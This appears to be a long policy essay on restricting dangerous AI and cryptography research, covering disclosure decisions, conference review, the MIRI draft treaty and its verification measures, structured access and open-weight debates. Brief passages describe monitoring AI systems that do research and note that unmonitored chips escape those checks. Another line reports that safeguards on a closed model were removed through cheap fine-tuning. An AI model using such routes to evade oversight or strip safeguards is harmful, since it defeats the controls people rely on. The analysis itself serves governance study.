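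Anthropic could have published a short statement days earlier saying that no working system was at risk. According to The Block, Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had a draft, asked why the company had left it to people like him to reassure the public. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that experts who spoke to CNN also said the lack of information had caused unnecessary alarm. The Soviet physicist Flerov correctly inferred from silence in 1942 that a weapon was being developed, but in this case people inferred a much greater danger than the papers contained.

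### Why the attack was impractical

Anthropic released four papers based on results from unreleased Claude models. The main one describes a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time as the problem gets larger.

The effect on security depends on the size of the problem. Suppose one attack takes 2ⁿ steps and a newer one takes n^(log₂ n). When n is 1,024, the older attack needs 2¹⁰²⁴ steps and the newer one only 2¹⁰⁰. But if each step of the newer attack takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much computation, it needs the equivalent of 2¹¹⁰⁰ of the older attack's steps, so the older attack is still faster. When n is 2,048, the newer attack is much faster, needing the equivalent of 2¹¹²¹ steps against 2²⁰⁴⁸. These numbers are only illustrative, but the published method is also faster than known methods for very large keys and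 much slower for the keys people actually use.

The review group called the required computation "galactic". The Tech Portal gives its size as a number with at least 302 digits, which corresponds to about 2¹⁰⁰⁰. According to NPR, the attack would need a quantum computer with more parts than the observable universe has atoms.

Experts disagreed about how worried to be. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, a member of the review group, called the attack "very, very theoretical". Aaronson thought that if the result was correct, people could no longer assume these structured lattice problems were hard for quantum computers. Anthropic still rated both standards among the strongest available, but said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, which are slower to use.

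The review group and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum encryption, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. They also recommended systems that let engineers quickly replace a broken cipher. The review group expects researchers to improve the attack, so publishing it gave both defenders and possible attackers a starting point. But defenders had years to use it, because nobody has a suitable quantum computer.

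### OpenAI's need-to-know rule

On the day Anthropic published, The Information reported that OpenAI had told its researchers to stop using its models on mathematical problems whose solutions might break encryption. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, reportedly warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet" and do more damage than the PHP flaws. The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI continued its internal work on breaking encryption but moved it to a need-to-know basis.

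OpenAI has not confirmed the report, which rests on one outlet's reading of an internal message. Other outlets have changed the report's meaning when repeating it. Nieuws.nl's Dutch summary, *OpenAI waarschuwt voor AI bij wiskundige vraagstukken*, makes the order sound like a ban on using AI for mathematical and algorithmic problems in general. The reporter who broke the story described a narrower order that covered cryptography questions and open-ended research on them.

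The reported rule restricts who may look for a result, as well as who may publish it. Employees can't leak a result they never looked for, but OpenAI also can't warn anyone about a weakness it has avoided finding, and another group may find it first. Chris Peikert, a cryptographer in the review group, argued for nearly the opposite policy in an article on 20 November. He wanted AI companies to give academics access to their strongest models and to publish failed attacks too, so that people could judge which ciphers had survived serious testing.

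OpenAI's restraint did not stop other companies from publishing on cryptography. Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, one of the areas that Chen reportedly told OpenAI staff to avoid. The week before, Google had published a new factoring algorithm, which Aaronson considered important in theory but useless for breaking encryption in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic had also published, on the same day, proofs that the classes VP and VNP in theoretical computer science are different. If two laboratories can prove the same theorem at nearly the same time, a laboratory that withholds a finding about encryption cannot assume that others won't discover it.

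Anthropic tested whether the method could threaten real systems, found that it could not, and then released it. The episode therefore doesn't show that Anthropic would have published a working attack, or what happens when one company withholds a dangerous result that a rival also has.

In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, a commentary from 5 December, Mowshowitz (2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic both made further discoveries that they did not release. He links these discoveries to an NSA advisory urging a move to post-quantum encryption, and to a joint warning from large companies and AI laboratories. He relies on press reports, and notes that some people thought the coverage exaggerated. The NSA's advice suggests that the discoveries concern older encryption systems, but nobody has confirmed this publicly.

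If Mowshowitz's account is right, two competitors were withholding a result that worried the government, and had warned people to change their systems without explaining how those systems could be attacked. This resembles coordinated disclosure, except that replacing encryption takes years instead of weeks. By early December the companies had been silent for only a few days, which is little evidence of whether they can keep such a secret for years. The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* traces the earlier rumours partly to vague posts by the companies' employees.

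### Ethics review at conferences

Much AI research never passes through a frontier company's review, but a conference might still stop a dangerous paper. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, introduced ethics review in 2020. Usually, a reviewer who sees a possible problem flags the paper, and people with relevant expertise then write a separate assessment. The authors can reply or promise changes. The organisers make the final decision, and may accept the paper on condition that the authors fix the problem.

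NeurIPS rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds in 2020, according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021). The next year, reviewers flagged more than 200 papers, but mostly over matters such as privacy, consent and bias. A reviewer trained to notice such problems may not recognise a method that would help an attacker. The system also depends on busy volunteers to flag concerns, and authors have usually posted their papers online before the reviewers read them.

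Conferences sometimes exclude people for legal reasons. In March 2026 NeurIPS told authors that US sanctions prevented it from reviewing or publishing work from listed institutions, and linked to a search tool that included the Entity List, which covers many Chinese companies and universities. Chinese scientific bodies called for a boycott or withdrew support. NeurIPS apologised within days and said the rule applied only to a much shorter list of sanctioned parties.

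The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was involved in the 1977 cryptography dispute, made a similar reversal in 2019. It stopped employees of the Chinese company Huawei from reviewing papers, then let them return after the US Commerce Department clarified the rules. In both cases, the organisers at first restricted more people than the law required. Neither rule was based on how dangerous a particular paper was, and the excluded authors could still have posted their work online.

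### Preprint servers and code hosts

AI researchers mostly post preprints on arXiv. Its moderators check that a paper is scholarly and belongs in the chosen subject, but they do not routinely assess how someone might misuse it. The biology server bioRxiv does screen for work that could endanger public health. Websites that host code and models usually act after publication, in response to complaints.

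| Where | What it refused | Reason | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2020 | Four papers | Ethical concerns | Organisers did not name them, so outsiders can't trace them |
| GitHub, 2021 | Code for attacking Microsoft's Exchange email servers | Attacks were under way | Another researcher posted similar code within days |
| Hugging Face, 2022 | GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a hateful message board | Harmful output | Users had downloaded it over 1,000 times, and copies remained elsewhere |
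| arXiv, from 2025 | Unreviewed surveys and opinion papers in computer science | Too many poor papers, many written with AI | Authors can post them elsewhere or return after peer review |

GitHub's removal of the exploit code was especially controversial because Microsoft owns GitHub and also made the vulnerable software. Security researchers complained that Microsoft was protecting itself. Microsoft had already released a patch, but tens of thousands of servers still lacked it. GitHub later clarified that it allows exploit code for research but can restrict code that criminals are using in attacks.

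As with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the hosts could make a file harder for casual users to find but could not recall copies. The table also leaves out any removals that nobody noticed.

### What machine-learning researchers think

Conference review and voluntary rules depend on researchers' cooperation. In September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest GPT-2 model, Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference. Of the 3,030 researchers they contacted, 524 (17 percent) completed at least part of the survey. Respondents were more likely than nonrespondents to work at universities and had fewer citations.

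Zhang and colleagues asked whether companies, governments and universities that do machine-learning research should have a strong norm or policy of reviewing the ethics of publication beforehand. Fifty-nine percent of respondents agreed, though only 20 percent agreed strongly. Support was higher among people who knew more about AI safety or gave it a higher priority. Zhang and colleagues described the review as a serious discussion and did not mention that anyone could veto the paper, so the results can't show that a majority would accept a ban.

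Eighty-four percent of the surveyed researchers also thought that authors must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22 percent said the same of the trained model. Respondents thought that sharing code and training data should be encouraged but not required. Answers did not differ significantly between people in universities and those in companies.

These views would make it easier to restrict weights than ideas, but a rival laboratory may need only the description that 84 percent of respondents wanted authors to publish. Researchers might also object less to a review run by scientists than to one run by officials. On a trust scale from 0 to 3, scientific associations and international research organisations scored above 2, while respondents working in the United States gave the US military 0.73.

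Attitudes may have changed a lot since the survey. Most respondents had probably never had to decide whether to publish a model that could break into computer systems. Companies also withheld less in 2019, so a researcher who favoured review then may have had in mind occasional exceptions to open publication rather than six-month embargoes on important papers.

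## Proposals for restrictions that hold across borders

A company's or conference's review binds only the people who work or submit papers there, and a national ban applies mostly within that country. The most sweeping proposal for closing these gaps is for governments everywhere to ban the same research. Milder proposals would control who can use the results, or set conditions on funding and publication.

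### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI, which adopted its own nondisclosure policy in 2018. They want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 needed, and monitor runs above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.

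These limits would become ineffective if research continued. The draft relies on an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take 10²² a little over four years from now. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could own without monitoring, can perform that many operations in about a week.

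The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- methods for training AI outside monitored facilities or evading the computing limits;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- better designs for those chips.

Work on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, would stay free if it did not advance general abilities.

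A technical body would class each restricted topic as controlled or banned. Scientists could continue controlled research, but their government would have to monitor it and let the body review it. Nobody could do banned research. The body could move topics between the two classes as circumstances changed.

Each government would have to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from doing banned research or assisting it, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues made this list long because a project can span several countries. A company in one country might employ someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and all three governments would then have a duty to act.

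The cheaper training method in the earlier example, from co-authors in the United States, the Netherlands and China, could well be banned research under this draft. If all three countries had joined, each government would have to stop its own author, and any member state would have to stop a journal or preprint server on its territory from carrying the paper. The draft also requires a secure way to report and contain banned methods that researchers discover by accident.

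Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They propose reaching the treaty in stages, starting with measures that build trust between governments.

### Who might break the rules

In his 2026 paper on verification, Scher considers three kinds of violator. A state might run a covert project with skilled security staff and a secret data centre. An established AI company would be well known and generally law-abiding, but very good at the forbidden work. Rogue academics would have fewer resources and might act out of conviction. They would probably make progress slowly, or through an entirely new approach to AI.

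Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance or make violations harder, in four groups.

| Target | Number | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants | A small project leaves few traces |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, review before publication | Undeclared groups escape it |
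| Monitored chips | 5 | Checks on training runs and on how people use AI models | Secret chips escape it |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Keeping algorithms, data and the most capable research models secure | It cannot undo earlier leaks |

Within each group he ranks the measures by an informal judgement of costs and benefits. He puts whistleblowers first among the measures against covert projects, and review before publication eighth of the twelve for declared organisations. This low rank makes sense, because a company could obey every rule on publishing and still use a banned method in private.

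### Checks on papers and methods

In a system of pre-publication review, high-risk organisations and researchers would submit their results to inspectors, who would check for banned research. Software could speed this up. But computer scientists often work semi-publicly, for instance in open code repositories, so those doing high-risk work would have to stop working this way long before they had a paper to submit. The NSA's voluntary review in the 1980s covered a few dozen cryptographers, while this system might have to cover tens of thousands of people.

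Researchers might also have to register their plans in advance. Scher thinks this would mainly prevent accidental violations, although a deliberate violator would find it harder to plead ignorance.

Inspectors could read the open literature, as the International Atomic Energy Agency already does when checking for undeclared nuclear work. This could identify an academic who posted a banned result, but by then others could have copied it. Inspectors might also notice when a productive group suddenly stopped publishing, as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov did with Western physicists in 1942.

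Whistleblowers could reveal work that nobody intends to publish. Scher suggests copying the reward program of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI draft would void any confidentiality agreement that forbids reporting and have member states offer asylum to informants and their families. Asylum may matter more than money to an employee of a secret state project, who would have little reason to trust her own government's protections.

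Companies could also avoid publishing or leaking the methods they already have. A new secret project would then have to start from open-source knowledge, which Scher estimates is perhaps several months behind the frontier. This would delay the project at the start, but it would not help inspectors tell whether the project had since caught up. Scher also notes that algorithmic secrets are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge.

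### What inspectors could detect

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested whether limits on chips would be enough to stop research. He catalogued 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in pre-training, the main stage of a model's training. He then estimated how much computing the experiments in each innovation's original paper took.

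A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of these innovations. The transformer, the design used in almost all current language models, was developed on one machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100. Other innovations needed more hardware. Testing ZeRO, a way of spreading training over many chips, took very little total computation but required the capacity of about 50 H100s.

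The estimate that about half of the innovations would have survived the cap is rough. Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported, so he missed failed attempts and some later tests at larger scale. But researchers might have managed with less computing if they had had fewer chips. He also left out closed models and everything developers do after pre-training, such as teaching a model to reason. The hardware used to develop a typical innovation was roughly doubling each year, and on that trend it would reach about 1,000 H100s in 2028. A cap might therefore restrict future research more than it would have restricted past research.

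The MIRI draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, twice the size of Barnett's cap. By his figures, chip controls alone would have left at least half of the innovations he studied possible, which explains why the draft also bans research. Barnett works at MIRI and helped write the draft, but his conclusion suggests that the research ban would be hard to enforce, because the experiments that chip limits would miss are also the ones that inspectors would find hardest to detect.

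People may be easier to watch than small computing clusters. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and the wider group able to advance the frontier plausibly numbers in the tens of thousands. Inspectors could interview many of them and notice if several left their jobs at once.

Criminal penalties would discourage others. Scher informally guesses, without data, that 1 to 10 percent of the earlier research effort would remain. If progress fell in proportion, a year of today's progress would take between 10 and 100 years. Progress would probably fall by less, because the people who continued might be unusually able or have a state's support.

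### When AI systems do the research

These restrictions would be harder to enforce if AI systems took over the research. At present a secret project needs computing power and scarce experts, who may talk to friends, refuse to take part or report the project. Scher expects that AI systems may eventually do most or all of the work, so that a project would need only computing power. Its owner could copy the AI researchers at will and run smaller ones on ordinary computers. Investigators would have fewer people to interview or use as informants.

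Monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person. Inspectors could screen what users ask AI models to do, or allow monitored chips to run only approved models. Scher also suggests limiting code to 5 percent of a new model's training data to make the model worse at AI research. But nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability, and none of these measures would apply to unmonitored chips.

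Computing power might still limit automated research. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* argues that as new ideas become almost effortless to produce, the bottleneck will shift to testing them. Testing in AI research mostly requires chips, rather than the patients and years of trials needed in drug research. An automated project could therefore generate thousands of ideas but would need a larger and more visible cluster to find out which worked at scale.

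### How long an agreement could last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries. They can sustain the pause as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to catch up with the frozen frontier, and the other country has less time to respond. In Gan's example, cooperation holds for 18.9 months. Matched and verified safety research extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months.

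These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts, but they are far short of the decades MIRI has in mind. The MIRI draft partly addresses the problem because it would require tracking every new AI chip and ban research on better chips, though it would let factories keep making existing designs.

Arms-control treaties have ended early or broken down. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers START, the 1991 treaty that limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, perhaps the closest precedent because of its detailed verification. The Soviet Union collapsed before the treaty's 15 years were up, and Russia later suspended its participation in a successor, accusing the United States of violations. A research treaty would be harder to repair. A country that left could publish everything its scientists had held back, and persuading it to rejoin would not make that research secret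 again.

### Sharing the use of a model

A much narrower approach is to let people use a dangerous system without publishing it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a form of managed access in which people use an AI model through a controlled service, usually online, without receiving the model file. The developer decides who may use the model and for what, and prevents users from altering or copying it.

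Shevlane thinks this is better than publishing some details and withholding others. People usually have either too little practical knowledge to use a technology at all or enough to use it for almost anything. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the code that made it produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could do nothing with it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the whole chatbot.

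Structured access works across borders because foreign customers can use a model that stays on the developer's servers. But it protects the system, not the idea behind it, so another laboratory could still rediscover the method. Users might also copy some of the model's abilities by distillation. The developer can make this harder but not prevent it, for example by limiting how many questions each user can ask.

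Foreign users also depend on the developer's home government. When the American order of June 2026 took Anthropic's models offline, businesses and governments in allied countries had no contractual remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. They propose that states negotiate guarantees of access and that smaller countries pool resources to build regional AI capability. A guarantee would offer little protection if the supplying country could cancel it by citing national security.

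An independent body could make access less dependent on one company. Shevlane suggests a central hub that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who could use each capability. IBBIS does something similar for protein-design data, on a much smaller scale. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) calls for standard rules on academic access, and asks how to keep such schemes from favouring already well-connected institutions. A hub for the most capable AI models would attract thieves, and its host country might be able to close it.

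### Common rules for journals and funders

Leading journals and conferences could also agree to apply the same test to dangerous papers, so that a paper refused by one could not be published by another. This might have kept the horsepox paper out of *PLOS ONE*, but in AI it would do little unless preprint servers and code hosts joined too. Chinese researchers would also need to trust that the rule was not a disguised sanction, which may be difficult after NeurIPS wrongly excluded many Chinese institutions in 2026.

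Funders can restrict research across borders more easily, because a grant can carry conditions about what its recipient does abroad. The 2025 US order on pathogen research works this way. Scher and colleagues think countries could begin by restricting funding and publication, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. They also cite a programme that, from 1994, paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. Grant conditions would be less effective in AI, where companies can pay for research themselves. Restricting that research would require something like the MIRI draft, which also bans private funding.

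### Countries outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause might gain a couple of years before somebody else did. They expect most other countries to join under pressure from the two powers. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to countries that stayed out, and could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, disrupt a dangerous project.

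Denying chips to a country would not stop a scientist there from posting a paper. However, people inside the coalition would find it hard to use the paper's method on a large scale, because inspectors would check training runs in monitored facilities for new methods. The method would still be available to anyone with a small or secret cluster.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting open-weight models could make the world less safe. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, points out that only 39 countries have public cloud data centres and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. Most countries can't train an advanced model, but they can download one and adapt it. If rich countries restrict open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects users to turn to unofficial copies, foreign cloud services, or suppliers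 beyond the reach of Western rules.

The evidence for this displacement is mixed. Smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to US prosecutors. But Gomes also cites a survey in which 69 percent of organisations knew or suspected that their staff used forbidden AI tools. Employees evading an office rule is little evidence of what happens when a developer never releases a model.

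Gomes also argues that restricting weights misses the real weakness, which is that further training can remove a model's safeguards. Researchers did this to a closed OpenAI model with ten examples for less than 20 cents. This only partly weakens the case for restricting weights, because OpenAI can inspect or stop retraining on its own service but could not if people had the weights on their own computers.

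Gomes would build safeguards into chips instead. These safeguards would securely record large training runs, restrict the most capable models to approved machines, and report regularly to an overseer. An international body modelled on the IAEA would supervise the system, with regional authorities to give poorer countries a say. Older chips without these features would stay in use for years, and the scheme would not affect published ideas. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and objects mainly to imposing them without an alternative.

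This case is strongest when applied to smaller countries and defenders, who lose access through no fault of their own. The MIRI draft would reduce that loss by letting people keep using existing models, but it would not allow them better models, even if attackers had secretly obtained some.

### Free speech and surveillance

A worldwide ban on publishing would conflict with the American presumption against prior restraint. The MIRI draft relies on the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent but acknowledges that the courts have never settled whether "born secret" rules are constitutional. A treaty would not settle that question either. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), four Supreme Court justices wrote that an international agreement cannot free the government from the Constitution's limits. American courts could therefore refuse to enforce the publication ban even if the United States signed the treaty.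 A ban on running certain experiments would probably be easier to defend than a ban on describing them.

Under the draft, inspectors would interview researchers, track their employment and be stationed inside some organisations. Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers to repress opponents or suppress legitimate research. He prefers automated checks that reveal only possible violations, and considers whistleblower channels among the least intrusive measures.

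Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because superintelligence could give its owners, perhaps as few as one to ten people, unrivalled power. This will not persuade someone who doubts that superintelligence is near, since they would be accepting immediate surveillance for a benefit that might never come. Gomes proposes safeguards for chip controls that could also apply here. Several parties would have to approve any enforcement action, outsiders could audit the records, and the rules would expire unless members renewed them. These safeguards might restrain an international body, but would do less to restrain a government that already spies on its scientists.

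### Deciding in advance what is dangerous

Any of these bans would require someone to recognise a dangerous finding early, which could be hard. The transformer's inventors, for example, presented it in 2017 mainly as a better method for machine translation, so a reviewer applying the MIRI draft's exemption for specific applications might have allowed its publication. According to an estimate in the draft, the transformer cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about seven, equal to around two years of ordinary progress.

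The technical body could later reclassify such a method, but by then the paper would already be public. A broader ban would catch more of these cases, but also many harmless projects that nobody could tell apart from them. Scher and colleagues accept that the restrictions might have to be somewhat broad within AI. They would let researchers ask for a ruling before starting a project, though the ruling could still change halfway through.

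Scher also suggests testing new models for gains in ability that the permitted methods cannot explain. Inspectors who found such a gain would know they had missed something, but the tests would not identify the method, which might already have spread by then.
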